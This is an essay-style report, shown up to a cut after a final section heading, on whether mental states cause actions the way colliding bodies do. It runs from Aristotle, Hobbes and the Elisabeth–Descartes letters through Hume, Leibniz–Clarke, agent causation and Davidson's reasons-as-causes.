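# Do minds cause actions the way one body pushes another?

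## Causation by contact, and what it would require of a mind

When one billiard ball strikes another and the second rolls away, hardly anyone doubts that the impact made it roll. Most people will agree just as readily that when someone wants coffee and reaches for a cup, the wanting made the hand move. Philosophers use the term "mental causation" for the influence of mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, on what a body does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives everyday examples, such as the pain of a sprained ankle making someone go to the freezer for an ice pack, or an intention to go to the cinema making someone get into a car. If deliberating and deciding had no influence on behaviour, it would be hard to see why anyone should be held responsible for what their body does.

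We say that one ball causes another to move and that a wish for coffee causes a hand to move, but it isn't obvious that the same thing happens in both cases. When the balls collide, they touch at a particular moment, one gains motion as the other loses it, and an onlooker who knows that they are solid seems to see why the second has to move. If a wish moves a hand in the same way, the wish must happen at some time before the movement, and an unbroken series of steps must run from it to the fingers. If it doesn't, then either wishes don't cause movements or much causation looks nothing like a collision.

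### From four causes to one

Pushing was once a small part of what philosophers meant by a cause. In *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished four ways to explain why a thing exists or a change happens. The material cause is what the thing comes out of, such as the bronze of a statue. The formal cause is the pattern or definition, such as the two-to-one ratio that makes a musical interval an octave. The efficient cause is the source of a change, as a father is of his child. The final cause is the end that something serves, such as health when a man walks to stay well. A thing can have several of these causes at once, as a statue has both the sculptor and the bronze. Two things can also cause each other in different senses, as when hard work produces fitness and fitness is the goal of the work.

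The man out walking is already a case of mental causation, or close to one. Aristotle would give health as the final cause of the walk, but the efficient cause would have to be something in the man himself, since health he doesn't yet have can't start his legs moving. Aristotle also counted a broad range of things as efficient causes, including a man who gives advice. An adviser doesn't have to touch anyone, and nothing in the list of four causes requires an efficient cause to touch what it changes.

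An efficient cause can be near its effect or far from it. The proximate cause is the last one before the effect. If a cue strikes a white ball and the white ball strikes a red one, the stroke of the cue and the impact of the white ball are both efficient causes of the red ball's motion, but only the impact is the proximate cause. In the coffee example, the pull of the muscles on the arm bones is the proximate cause of the reach, and the wish comes earlier in the chain. So a philosopher who thinks that wishes act like billiard balls doesn't have to show that the wish acts directly on the hand, only that an unbroken chain of causes connects the two.

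In the seventeenth century the mechanical philosophers set out to explain natural change by the size, shape and motion of pieces of matter. From Aristotle's list of causes they kept efficient causation for bodies, modelled it on impact, and dropped most of the others. Thomas Hobbes went further than most, arguing in *Concerning Body* (1655) that formal and final causes are really efficient causes too. He wrote that a final cause has a place only in things that have sense and will, and promised to prove that even there it is an efficient cause. On this view, someone who walks for his health is moved by his present desire for health, not by the future health itself, and Hobbes took that desire to be the effect of earlier motions.

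Hobbes argues in *Concerning Body* that only a body "contiguous and moved" can cause motion. Two bodies can't occupy one place at the same time, and a body at rest stays at rest unless another body moves into its place and forces it out. If empty space or a third body at rest lies between a resting body and everything that moves, we can conceive of the resting body staying where it is, whatever the distant bodies are like. But Hobbes defines a cause as the whole set of conditions given which nobody can conceive of the effect failing to follow, so the distant bodies can't cause the resting body to move. The argument depends heavily on that definition of a cause.

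Others held the same rule about bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Philosophy of Science* says that on the orthodox version of the corpuscular hypothesis, the theory that matter consists of tiny particles, bodies affect one another only locally and by impact. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia had this rule in mind when she asked Descartes in 1643 how an immaterial soul could move a body. In 1687, Isaac Newton's *Principia* described a force of gravity that seemed to break the rule for bodies as well. John Locke had written that bodies operate "by impulse, and nothing else", but he took this back in a letter of the late 1690s, which Downing quotes in *Locke's Metaphysics and Newtonian Metaphysics*. Locke still could not conceive of any other way for bodies to operate, but he now thought it too bold to limit God's power by his own narrow conceptions.

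Newton was also unhappy with the idea of bare attraction across a distance. Merz (1906) quotes his letters to the scholar Richard Bentley, where Newton called it inconceivable that lifeless matter should affect other matter without contact, unless something immaterial mediated. Merz also quotes Voltaire's remark that the Cartesians explain everything by an impulsion that people hardly understand, while Newton explains it by an attraction whose cause they understand no better. If Voltaire was right about impulsion, the collision of two billiard balls is familiar but not especially well understood, so it is an odd standard for deciding whether a wish can cause an action.

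### Four requirements

In this report, the contact model is the view that a mental state causes an action the way one body pushes another. It has four requirements.

1. Prior event: the cause is something that happens, and it happens before the effect.
2. Unbroken connection: a continuous series of steps, with no gap in space or time, runs from the cause to the effect.
3. Transfer: something, such as motion or energy, passes from the cause to the effect.
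4. Intelligibility: the nature of the cause shows why this effect follows.

This report divides the requirements into four so that a case that fails one can still be tested against the others. Few authors hold all four. Even Hobbes, who described a world of colliding bodies, did not. He argued in *Concerning Body* that when a hand moves a pen, motion does not pass from the hand into the pen, because then the pen could go on writing while the hand stood still. Instead, the pen gains a new motion of its own. Hobbes therefore rejected the transfer requirement. He also held that the effect occurs at the same instant the cause is complete, which leaves little of the requirement that the cause come first.

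Aristotle also held that causes actually at work begin and end together with their effects. A builder, for example, is building for exactly as long as the house is being built. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, collects later examples, including Immanuel Kant's ball that dents the cushion it lies on, and two bodies in Newtonian space whose masses at each instant cause their attraction at that instant. The mental case raises a further difficulty about what counts as an event. A wish for coffee may come over someone at five past ten, but she may have believed all morning, without thinking about it, that there was coffee in the cup. Yet she would not have reached for the cup without that belief. A defender of the contact model can say that the onset of the wish, or her noticing the cup, was the event that triggered the action, but must still account for the standing belief.

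As for connection, many philosophers have felt that a cause must have some interface with its effect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental causation treats this as a thesis in its own right: any causal relation requires a nexus. Writers in the tradition of David Hume reject it. The thesis is weaker than the demand for contact, which is a reason to state the requirement in terms of connection. Physicists later filled the space between the sun and a planet with a field, and a field gives a continuous link where no two solid things touch. For a wish to meet the requirement it would have to be somewhere, or at least the physical state that realises it would. (A physical state realises a mental state when being in the first is, on that occasion, what being in the second consists in.)

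Transfer is a stricter requirement. Descartes claimed that an effect can contain nothing that was not already in its total efficient cause. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects this claim with the transference theory of causation, on which something persists from cause to effect and so links them. It is easy to name what persists when billiard balls collide, but much harder with a wish. The notable feature of a wish for coffee is its content, or what it is about, and a contracting muscle contains nothing about coffee.

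Hume attacked the intelligibility requirement. According to Kistler, Hume thought that we can observe one event coming before another and touching it, but that the difference between this and causation lies in us, because after enough repetitions we expect the second event when we see the first. Hume also applied Hobbes's kind of test to collisions. Anyone can imagine two billiard balls meeting and both stopping dead. If something is a cause only when we can't conceive of it occurring without its effect, then impact doesn't cause motion either.

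A wish for coffee seems to make its effect easier to understand than a billiard ball does. If someone wants coffee and believes that the cup holds some, it is plain why she reaches for the cup instead of whistling. But this is a different kind of explanation from Hobbes's, in which a moving body is supposed to make motion intelligible because two solid things can't share a place. The wish and the belief make the reach intelligible because reaching is a sensible thing to do, given what she wants and believes. Some philosophers conclude that reasons do not work as prior causes at all. Others think that the same state can both show the point of an action and bring it about. On either view, the fact that the reach makes sense is not evidence that anything pushed the hand.

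### Two stones and one bottle

Newer discussions of causation focus more on choosing between two ideas of it than on contact. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall calls these ideas dependence and production, and argues that "cause" covers both.

Dependence is the simpler idea. An event e depends on an event c when, had c not occurred, e would not have occurred. Write O(c) for "c occurs" and read the sign □→ as "if this were so, then that would be so". The simplest theory of this kind then counts c as a cause of e when c and e are wholly distinct events, both of them occur, and

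¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e).

Hall takes a rule for reading the conditional from Tim Maudlin. We take the state of the world at the time c happened, change only what is needed to remove c, and let events run forward under the actual laws. The rule excludes reasoning backwards from the absence of c to the absence of whatever caused it.

Production is one event helping to bring about another. Hall gives no one-line definition of it, but he ties it to three principles. It is transitive: if a produces b and b produces c, then a produces c. It is local, since a continuous sequence of intermediate events links producers to what they produce. And it is intrinsic, which means roughly that, under given laws, whether a process is causal depends on what goes on inside it and not on its surroundings. He grants that action at a distance is possible, so locality may be a fact about our world and not part of the idea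 of a cause. His account does not include transfer, though in ordinary collisions energy and momentum pass along the sequence.

The two ideas usually lead to the same answer, but they differ when there is a backup. In Hall's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy throws a split second earlier, so her stone breaks the bottle and Billy's flies through the space where it used to be. Everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the breakage and Billy's did not. But by the test of simple dependence, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because without it Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. Billy's throw is not a cause by this test either, since the bottle would also have broken without it.

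A natural repair is to look for a chain of dependence instead of a single link. This works if Billy lowers his arm when he sees Suzy throw. By the time her stone is halfway to the bottle, he has already given up, so if the stone vanished then, the bottle would survive. The breakage therefore depends on the stone's being halfway there, which in turn depends on Suzy's throw. But in the original story Billy's stone is already in the air. If Suzy's stone vanished at any point in its flight, the bottle would still break, so no such chain connects her throw to the breakage.

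Another repair is to define the effect more precisely. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later and in a slightly different way, so perhaps this exact breaking depends on her throw. Hall replies that a gust of wind that nudges her stone also changes how the bottle breaks, yet we don't say that the gust broke the bottle. He also uses a variant that Stephen Yablo suggested to him, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with an onboard computer. The computer is programmed to make the bottle break at exactly this time and in exactly this way if Suzy's stone strays even slightly. Her stone doesn't stray, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her throw still causes the breaking, even though nothing about the breaking depends on it.

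If causation is production, Suzy's throw is the cause, as it should be, because a continuous sequence of events leads from her hand to the glass and none leads there from Billy's. The sequence would have been almost the same if Suzy had been alone, and then nobody would hesitate to call her throw the cause. Billy's presence mainly affects what would have happened if she had not thrown.

The bottle example also works with a person. A woman wants coffee and reaches for her cup. If she hadn't wanted coffee, a colleague would have asked her a second later to pass the cup, and her hand would have made the same movement. Her reaching therefore doesn't depend on her wish. Yet she reached because she wanted coffee, and the request, which was never made, played no part. Anyone who explains this in terms of production needs a process that leads from the wish to the hand, and so accepts the requirement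 of connection. That process is harder to observe than the stone's flight.

One account of such processes is the conserved-quantity theory, which Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed in the 1990s. A conserved quantity is one whose total stays the same in a closed system, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. On this theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction is a meeting of two paths at which the objects exchange some of that quantity. The path of a moving billiard ball is a causal process, and the ball's collision with another is a causal interaction. A shadow's path along a wall is neither, because the shadow has no energy or momentum of its own.

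In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward gives an interventionist definition of causation. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or change how likely Y is. An intervention sets X from outside, overriding whatever normally fixes it. It affects Y only through X and is not correlated with Y's other causes. A drug trial that assigns patients to treatment randomly comes close. The definition does not specify any path, contact or transfer between X and Y, so it is easy to apply where nobody knows the mechanism.

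Causal models and process accounts may not be rivals in every respect. Kistler argues that causal models, the kind of tool Woodward uses, deal with types, while process accounts deal with particular events. Whether wanting coffee makes people reach for cups would then be a different sort of question from whether a particular wish moved a particular hand on Tuesday morning.

### What speaks for the contact model

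A theory of causation has to distinguish causes from things that merely accompany an effect, and regular succession alone can't do this. As Kistler recounts, Thomas Reid objected that on Hume's theory day would cause night and night would cause day. Suppose, similarly, that a man's thirst always makes him sigh before it makes him reach for a glass. The reach always follows the sigh, but on the contact model the sigh doesn't cause it, because no process leads from one to the other. Hall's analysis of production gives the right result in a case of the same form, where one neuron sets off two others and only one of those two triggers a further firing. But if the sigh were suppressed and the thirst left alone, the man would still reach for the glass, so accounts based on dependence or on Woodward's interventions also imply that the sigh is not a cause. The example therefore counts only against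 theories of bare regularity.

Backups are stronger evidence, because simple dependence does fail in those cases. Defenders of dependence can reply that we should hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone hits nothing, then ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. The bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw counts as a cause. But this method needs a principle for choosing which facts to hold fixed, and it is fair to suspect that people choose them by looking at which stone got through. Production has hard cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes two wizards who cast the same spell on a prince on the same day, under a law of magic that only the first spell of the day counts. The first spell is the cause, but the magic may work without any intermediate process that distinguishes the two spells. According to the entry, no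 available theory of causation handles every case of this family. I think a story about magic weighs less than one about stones, at least when the subject is hands and muscles.

An investigator can also use the contact model to decide where to look. Hall points out that when we ask what led up to an event, we want to know what produced it. Someone who finds a broken bottle can search for the stone and trace its path back to a hand. Similarly, a physiologist can start from the moving arm and work back through muscle and nerve to the brain, inspecting each stage. Knowing only that the movement would not have happened without the wish gives her no such route to follow.

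Dependence matters more to someone deciding what to do. In another of Hall's examples, you care only that your team wins, and you are a poor player. If you sit out, the team is certain to win. If you play, it will probably lose, though if it wins, you will have helped to produce the victory. You should obviously sit out, because a sensible choice is based on how the result depends on what you do. This is in tension with Jaegwon Kim's claim that agency needs production, but Kim was concerned with how a mind moves its own body, while Hall's example is about what happens after the body has moved.

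Another drawback of following connections is that there are too many of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation, a woman throws a brick through a window while a bystander, Tom, looks on. Photons link Tom to the breaking glass. If he sprays purple paint into the air and the brick flies through it, a trail of paint links him to the glass as well. He did not break the window in either case. Some defenders of process theories accept that Tom is a cause, though a negligible one. Dowe treats the persistence of the paint and the flight of the brick as two processes that merely coincide. In a living brain, a great many processes connect with the one that ends in a reach for the cup. To find out which of them mattered, the physiologist would have to change one and see whether the hand still moves.

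## Elisabeth's question to Descartes, and the dispute over whether motives act like weights

In May 1643 Elisabeth of Bohemia was twenty-four and living in The Hague, where her family was in exile after her father lost the Bohemian throne. She had read Descartes's *Meditations*, which describes the soul as a thinking substance that takes up no space, and the body as an unthinking substance that does. In her first letter to him, she asked how such a soul could affect the "bodily spirits" and so bring about voluntary actions (*Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*, put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett, 2009). Physiologists of the day thought these spirits were a fine fluid that ran through the nerves and worked the muscles.

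Her argument is short enough to set out in full.

1. How a body moves depends on how much something pushes it, on the manner of the push, or on the surface and shape of the thing that pushes.
2. The amount and manner of a push require contact.
3. Surface and shape require extension, which means taking up space.
4. The soul, as Descartes describes it, has no extension, and an immaterial thing can't touch anything.
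5. So a soul of this kind can't move the bodily spirits.

Elisabeth relies on one of the contact model's four requirements, unbroken connection, in its strictest form. She says nothing about transfer, and she doesn't claim that a cause must resemble its effect. Stencil (2023), in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, points out that her complaint is about what a thing needs in order to move a body and whether Descartes's soul has it, not that two different substances can never affect each other.

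Descartes couldn't fault the logic, so he limited its first step, the contact model of motion, to bodies. He answered that we have a few basic notions and can understand each only through itself. The notion of extension applies to the body, the notion of thought applies to the soul, and a separate notion of their union covers the soul's power to move the body. In his view, people go wrong when they try to understand how a soul moves a body by comparing it to how one body moves another.

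Descartes used the example of weight to show that we can conceive of something moving a body without touching it. The scholastics, whose philosophy he wanted to replace, treated a rock's weight as a "real quality", something distinct from the rock that has the power to carry it toward the centre of the earth. People who think this way don't imagine the weight pressing on the rock as one surface presses on another, yet they have no trouble conceiving how it acts. Descartes believed the theory was false, and suggested that it seems natural because people know from their own experience what it is for something to move a body without contact, and then misapply that notion to rocks.

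Elisabeth replied in June that she couldn't see how a mistaken idea of weight should guide anyone to a correct idea of the soul. Descartes had promised to prove in his physics that weight doesn't work that way, and that proof ought to make people doubt that anything immaterial can push a body. Schwitzgebel notes in *Elisabeth of Bohemia 1, Descartes 0* (2023) that Descartes's own theory explained falling by contact, with light particles flying up from the spinning earth and displacing heavier ones. Schwitzgebel finds a dilemma in her reply. If rocks fall through contact, they are no example of motion without it, and if they don't, their fall would seem to need an immaterial cause too.

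That is a little unfair to Descartes, who used weight only to show that people can conceive of a mover that doesn't touch what it moves, and even a false theory can show that. But Elisabeth had also anticipated this defence. She wrote that the old idea of weight might be a fiction that people produced because they didn't know what really moves rocks. If so, the fact that they found it easy to believe is poor evidence that it describes anything possible.

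She added that she would find it easier to grant the soul matter and extension than to grant an immaterial thing the capacity to move a body. Descartes told her to go ahead, since this was simply to think of the soul as united with the body, and she would later find it easy to return to the distinction between them. He said that people come to understand the union through ordinary life and conversation, not through meditation. No reply survives to her July letter, in which she answered that she could tell from her senses that the soul moves the body, but not how.

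Commentators disagree about Elisabeth's main concern. Lisa Shapiro, in the introduction to her 2007 translation of the letters, took it to be how mind and body interact. Stencil thinks it was the nature of the soul. Elisabeth makes two points that don't depend on contact. Right after the argument about pushing, she asks for a definition of the soul apart from its thinking, and she doubts that anyone could prove that a soul thinks in the womb or in a deep faint. In June she raises the vapours, a bodily complaint that physicians blamed for mental disturbance. She finds it hard to understand how vapours could take away a soul's ability to reason if the soul has nothing in common with the body.

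Janssen-Lauret, in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*, also denies that she was a materialist, and cites a later letter in which Elisabeth judged the objections of the materialists Hobbes and Gassendi to be the least reasonable of all those made to the *Meditations*. On this reading, she wanted an efficient cause for the movement of the spirits, and thought the story about weight was a return to the formal causes of the scholastics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia* also describes her as committed to efficient causation, but open about which account of it to adopt. The first letter supports Stencil only in part. In Shapiro's translation, Elisabeth introduces her request for a definition with the words "This is why", so the puzzle about pushing is her reason for making it. Whichever concern came first, she treats the rule about what moves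 bodies as more secure than Descartes's account of the soul.

### Whether contact explains anything

We have reason to trust that rule over the soul only if we understand pushing better than willing. Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and follower of Descartes who later exchanged a few letters with Elisabeth, thought we had no insight into either. In *The Search for Truth*, he defines a true cause as one that the mind perceives to be necessarily connected to its effect. He finds no such connection between willing an arm to move and its moving. The arm does move when we will it, but we can conceive of the willing without the movement. Only the will of an all-powerful God meets this definition, because it would be a contradiction for such a being to will something that did not happen.

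Malebranche also argued from ignorance of anatomy. To move an arm, someone has to send animal spirits through the right nerves to the right muscles, yet people who have never heard of nerves move their arms as well as anatomists do, or better. A man at least knows what it would take to turn a tower upside down, even though he can't do it, but no man knows what he must do to the spirits to move a finger. Malebranche concluded that God moves the finger on the occasion of our willing it, which is why historians call his view occasionalism. He applied the same view to colliding bodies, holding that the impact of one ball is only the occasion on which God moves the next.

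A similar worry had already come up between Descartes and Elisabeth. In a letter of July 1644 about her health, Descartes wrote that the soul directs the spirits only indirectly, by willing or thinking of something else, and that the body is built so that certain movements naturally follow certain thoughts, as a blush follows shame. If this is right, a person can move an arm without knowing about the nerves, and Malebranche's second argument fails unless a cause has to know how it produces its effect, which nobody requires of a billiard ball. His first argument is harder to dismiss, but it depends on his definition of a true cause, much as Hobbes's argument about contact depended on his own definition.

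Hume, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, accepted that we perceive no necessary connection, even between colliding balls, but he did not appeal to God. Many people thought the will was an exception, because we seem to feel our own power when we move. Hume gave three reasons for doubting this. First, to perceive such a power we would need to understand how soul and body are united, and nothing in nature is more mysterious. Second, we would know why the will governs the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver, yet we learn these limits only from experience. For example, a man whose arm has suddenly become paralysed tries to move it with the same sense of command as a healthy man. Third, anatomy shows that the will acts first on muscles, nerves and animal spirits, or on something smaller still, and the limb moves only after a long series of events. If we felt the power, we would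 know its immediate effect, and most people don't.

The last reason is relevant to the contact model because Hume describes the kind of chain the model needs. He doesn't dispute that one event follows another from the brain to the hand, but he denies that being conscious of willing tells us anything about the chain, or that examining it would reveal why each step must follow. So a willed movement may meet the requirement of connection even if it fails the requirement of intelligibility, and the same is true of the billiard balls. Hume also used this point against the occasionalists, arguing that we understand how a divine mind moves matter no better than we understand how a body does. He thought it no harder to conceive of motion arising from volition than from impact.

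In a note, Hume gave a further reason why pushing seems easy to understand. An animal feels effort when it moves a heavy object and feels a blow when an object strikes it. He wrote that we are apt to transfer such feelings to lifeless things, as if one ball strained and the other felt the strain. Descartes had said something similar about the scholastics' account of the rock. If they are right, part of what people think they understand about a collision comes from their own experience of acting, so explaining action by comparing it to a collision is partly circular.

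Scholars dispute how far Malebranche anticipated Hume on this. Chamberlain (2021), in *The Most Dangerous Error*, reports a wide consensus that he did, but argues that Malebranche thought we do see one ball as making the other move, and that this experience is an illusion. On this reading, Malebranche and Hume disagree about what a collision looks like but agree that looking at one gives no knowledge of a necessary connection.

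### What gravity did to the demand for contact

Hume's argument left open the possibility that bodies always act by contact, even if nobody can see why. Newton's theory of gravity cast doubt on that too. It gave an exact law for the attraction between the sun and a planet, but no account of anything passing between them. In *A 2d Letter from Mr Newton in answer to some further Queries*, Newton asked Richard Bentley not to attribute to him the idea that gravity is essential to matter, because he did not pretend to know its cause. In a later letter, transcribed by The Newton Project, he rejected unmediated attraction across a distance and said that some agent must cause gravity, but he left his readers to consider whether it was material or immaterial. He was thus unwilling to rule out an immaterial mover for the planets, though Elisabeth, fifty years earlier, had found such a mover harder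 to accept than a material soul.

In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), the linguist Noam Chomsky concludes from this episode that Newton got rid of Descartes's machine and left the ghost in it alone, although historians often say that science got rid of the ghost. Descartes could state a problem about mind and body because he had a definite idea of body, as something extended that acts by contact. Physicists gave up that idea without putting a fixed one in its place, and "physical" came to mean roughly whatever the best theories describe. That left no settled notion of body for the mind to conflict with. In Chomsky's account, scientists also gave up seeking a world that makes sense to us and settled for theories that make sense to us.

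This is a good reply to anyone who objects to mental causation just because thoughts can't touch nerves, but it doesn't show that causation has no requirements. Gravity may not need contact, but it does depend on mass and distance, which determine how strongly a given planet pulls on a given moon. The pairing problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental causation calls it, is to explain why, when two exactly similar minds belong to two bodies, the first mind acts on the first body and not on the second. For two planets, the explanation is their positions. Descartes's souls have no position, and since the minds are exactly alike, no difference in their nature can explain the pairing either.

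Some dualists reply that a soul might have a power to move one particular body and no other, like a key that opens one lock but not an exact copy of it. The same entry questions whether such powers are possible, and a real key would open the copy too. When the earth pulls a stone, the stone also pulls the earth, and the total momentum stays the same. A soul that added energy to the brain would seem to break the conservation laws, though C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a soul might only redistribute the energy already there. The pairing problem is more serious than this one, because it revives Elisabeth's worry about extension without her premise about contact. However, it applies only to minds that have no location, not to a wish realised by a brain state.

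### Motives on a balance

Even people who have no worries about the soul may think of a choice as a small mechanical event, as when we speak of weighing reasons or of one consideration tipping the scales. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Samuel Clarke, an English theologian and friend of Newton, debated this picture in letters in 1715 and 1716. Leibniz defended the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a reason why it happens that way rather than another. He said Archimedes relied on this principle in assuming that a balance with equal weights on equal arms would stay at rest, since there is no reason for either side to sink. Leibniz accepted that motives work in a mind in a way that corresponds to how weights work in a balance. For example, a woman who wants coffee more than tea will take the coffee if nothing else bears on the choice.

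Clarke replied that a balance is passive. The weights act on it, and when they are equal nothing can move it. But an intelligent being has an active power and moves itself, sometimes on strong motives, sometimes on weak ones, and sometimes when the options don't differ at all. Someone with two identical cups of coffee in front of her will take one and drink it without waiting for either to look better.

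Leibniz gave up much of the comparison with weights in his last letter, where he wrote that, strictly speaking, motives do not act on the mind as weights act on a balance. The mind acts by virtue of its motives, which are its own dispositions to act. He objected that when Clarke says the mind can prefer the weaker motive, Clarke treats motives as if they were outside the mind, like weights in a pan, and as if the mind had some further disposition to accept or refuse them. For Leibniz, motives include all of the mind's dispositions, passions and faint impressions as well as reasons. In his *Theodicy* (1710), he had compared the mind instead to air under pressure in a glass vessel, which pushes on every part of the wall and breaks out where the glass is weakest. This comparison is still mechanical, but the force comes from inside.

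The two men agreed that nothing pushes the mind from outside, but they disagreed about whether its dispositions settle what it does. On the identical cups, Leibniz held that no two options are ever perfectly equal for anyone, because impressions too slight to notice will always favour one of them. This may be true, and psychologists have found many influences on choice that people don't notice. But no choice could count against the claim, which weakens it as a defence of the principle. Whichever cup she takes, Leibniz can say that something inclined her that way.

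Thomas Reid pressed this point in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). Philosophers who say the strongest motive always prevails need a way to measure strength. If they define the strongest motive as the one that prevails, their claim is trivially true. If they measure strength by how much effort it takes to resist a motive, or by how good a reason it is, then people sometimes act against the strongest motive. Reid compared competing motives to advocates arguing before a judge. It would be poor reasoning to call one advocate more powerful because he won, since the judge decides the case.

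A balance has no such problem, because we can weigh each weight separately before we put it in the pan. A defender of the comparison would have to do something similar for motives, perhaps by finding out what a person will pay for coffee on Monday and using the price to predict what she chooses on Tuesday. Such predictions can fail, so the defender can in principle answer Reid's charge of triviality. But successful predictions would show only that her choices depend in a regular way on what she wants, not that her wants work by pressing on anything.

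Reid's second argument was that motives influence action but do not act. A motive, he said, is something a person conceives, not a thing that exists, so it can neither act nor be acted on. It is more like advice, which a person is free to take or not. Aristotle had listed the adviser among efficient causes, but Reid used advice as his example of influence without efficient causation. His argument works well for a future goal, such as the health a man hopes to gain by walking. But it does not refute Hobbes's answer that the man's present desire for health, not the health itself, moves him.

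### Edwards and a cause that does not push

Jonathan Edwards, a New England theologian, had defended the rule of the strongest motive in *Freedom of the Will* (1754). He used "motive" for the whole of what moves or invites the mind to choose, whether one thing or many together, and held that the strongest motive always determines the will. This sounds like the balance again, but Edwards deliberately used the word "cause" more broadly than many writers, who kept it for things that have a positive influence in bringing something about. He counted as a cause any antecedent on which an event depends, if it is at least part of the reason why the event happens, or happens as it does, "whether it has any positive influence, or not".

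Edwards's example is the absence of the sun. In spring the sun's approach thaws the water by heating it. In winter its withdrawal doesn't act on the water, because an absence can't do anything, but it is part of the reason the water freezes then and not in June. Edwards counts both the approach and the withdrawal as causes. In the terms of this report, the sun's approach produces the thaw, while the freezing only depends on the sun's absence.

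With this definition, a motive can determine a choice without pushing anyone. Clarke objected that minds are not passive like balances, and Reid that motives don't act, but neither objection affects Edwards's position, which requires only a reliable connection between motive and choice. The image of the balance had conflated the claim that motives press on the will with the claim that they determine what it does, and Edwards could hold the second without the first. He still disagrees with Clarke and Reid about whether someone could have chosen otherwise with exactly the same motives, a question that no account of pushing would answer.

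Edwards's definition of a cause is so broad that the sun's absence and a warm sunbeam are causes in the same sense, so calling a motive a cause says very little about how it works. He doesn't explain what happens between wanting coffee and reaching for it, and he wasn't trying to. He wanted to show that choices have causes in the sense that matters for whether they are certain in advance, and he didn't need a mechanism to show that.

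### The agent as cause

In his own account, Reid held that an efficient cause, in the strict sense, is a being with the power to bring something about and the power not to, and that we get this idea from our own exertions. If a man raises his hand freely, the man is the cause. Philosophers now call this agent causation, because the cause is a person and not an event in or around the person. It abandons the first requirement of the contact model, that a cause be an event that happens at a particular time, as a collision does.

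Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). He began with a case from Aristotle in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. The staff's motion causes the stone's motion, and Chisholm called this kind of causation, of one event by another, transeunt causation. He argued that the man himself causes an event at the start of the chain, probably in his brain, and that no earlier event makes him cause it. Chisholm called this immanent causation. On this view, the contact model can describe every step from the brain event to the stone, but not how the man causes the brain event.

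Malebranche would have objected that a man who knows nothing about his brain can't be the one who moves things in it. Chisholm answered that people make many things happen without knowing it. Someone who picks up a cup displaces many particles of air, even if she has never heard of them. She intends to pick up the cup, and in doing so she also makes the event in her brain happen. This seems a fair answer to Malebranche, but it doesn't explain how a person causes an event in the brain. Chisholm admitted that he couldn't say what the causing consisted in, beyond the fact that the agent did it. But he thought that those who believe events cause other events are no better off, since they can't say what that causing consists in either. Hume had argued much the same about volition and impulse.

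The objection about timing is harder to answer. Suppose a woman has sat at her desk since nine and reaches for her coffee at five past ten. If the woman alone is the cause, the cause was fully present at nine, so it can't explain why she reached when she did. In *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934), Broad asked how an event could be determined to happen at a certain date if its total cause contained nothing to which a date applies. Edwards had made a related point against the defenders of free will in his day. He wrote that the soul's being active may explain why it acts at all, but not why it performs one act rather than another.

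A defender of agent causation can allow that events help explain when an agent acts. At five past ten the woman finished a paragraph and noticed the cup, which gave her a new reason and opportunity to act. Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent-Causal Power* (2009), proposes that an agent's reasons shape her power to act by making her more or less inclined to cause particular things. The timing of her action then depends on when she comes to have those reasons. This may still not explain why she reached at that moment and not two seconds later, but neither does any theory on which earlier events only make later ones probable, as with a radioactive atom, whose time of decay nothing fixes in advance. Critics reply that if noticing the cup explains when she acts, and wanting coffee explains what she does, nothing is left for the woman to explain as a separate cause. O'Connor answers that without her as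 a cause, events would lead to a movement that nobody controlled.

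## The climber who lets go: when the right mental state causes a movement in the wrong way

In 1963, a year before Chisholm revived the idea of the agent as a cause, Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* that an agent's wants and beliefs are enough to cause actions. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time were convinced that a reason could not cause anything. They thought that when we say Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, we are making his kneeling intelligible by showing what he was trying to do, rather than giving his decision as its cause.

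Davidson accepted that reasons make actions intelligible. A "primary reason", in his terms, is a desire or similar attitude in favour of actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Suppose he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Both desires make the trip equally sensible, but he may have gone for the haircut and not for the soda. On Davidson's account, this is because the desire for a haircut and the belief that goes with it caused him to go, and the desire for soda did not.

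Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main argument for the view that reasons are causes is that there seems to be no alternative. Other philosophers had said that we explain an action by redescribing it, putting it in context or fitting it into a pattern, but we can do all of that with the soda as easily as with the haircut. This problem became known as Davidson's challenge. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find some other difference between the reason a person acted on and the reasons she merely had. The argument depends on having considered all the alternatives, and philosophers have since proposed more.

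The contact model requires a prior event, and Davidson's theory needs a small adjustment to supply one. He held that causes are events, but wanting and believing are states, which can last for years. So he took the cause to be the onset of the state. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) gives the example of noticing a bottle on a desk, which is an event, whereas believing that it is there is a state. An action needs both a desire and a belief to be reasonable, but only one of them has to begin at the right moment. So a standing belief, such as the woman's belief that there was coffee in her cup, can help make an action reasonable without triggering it.

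### Whether a reason is too close to an action to cause it

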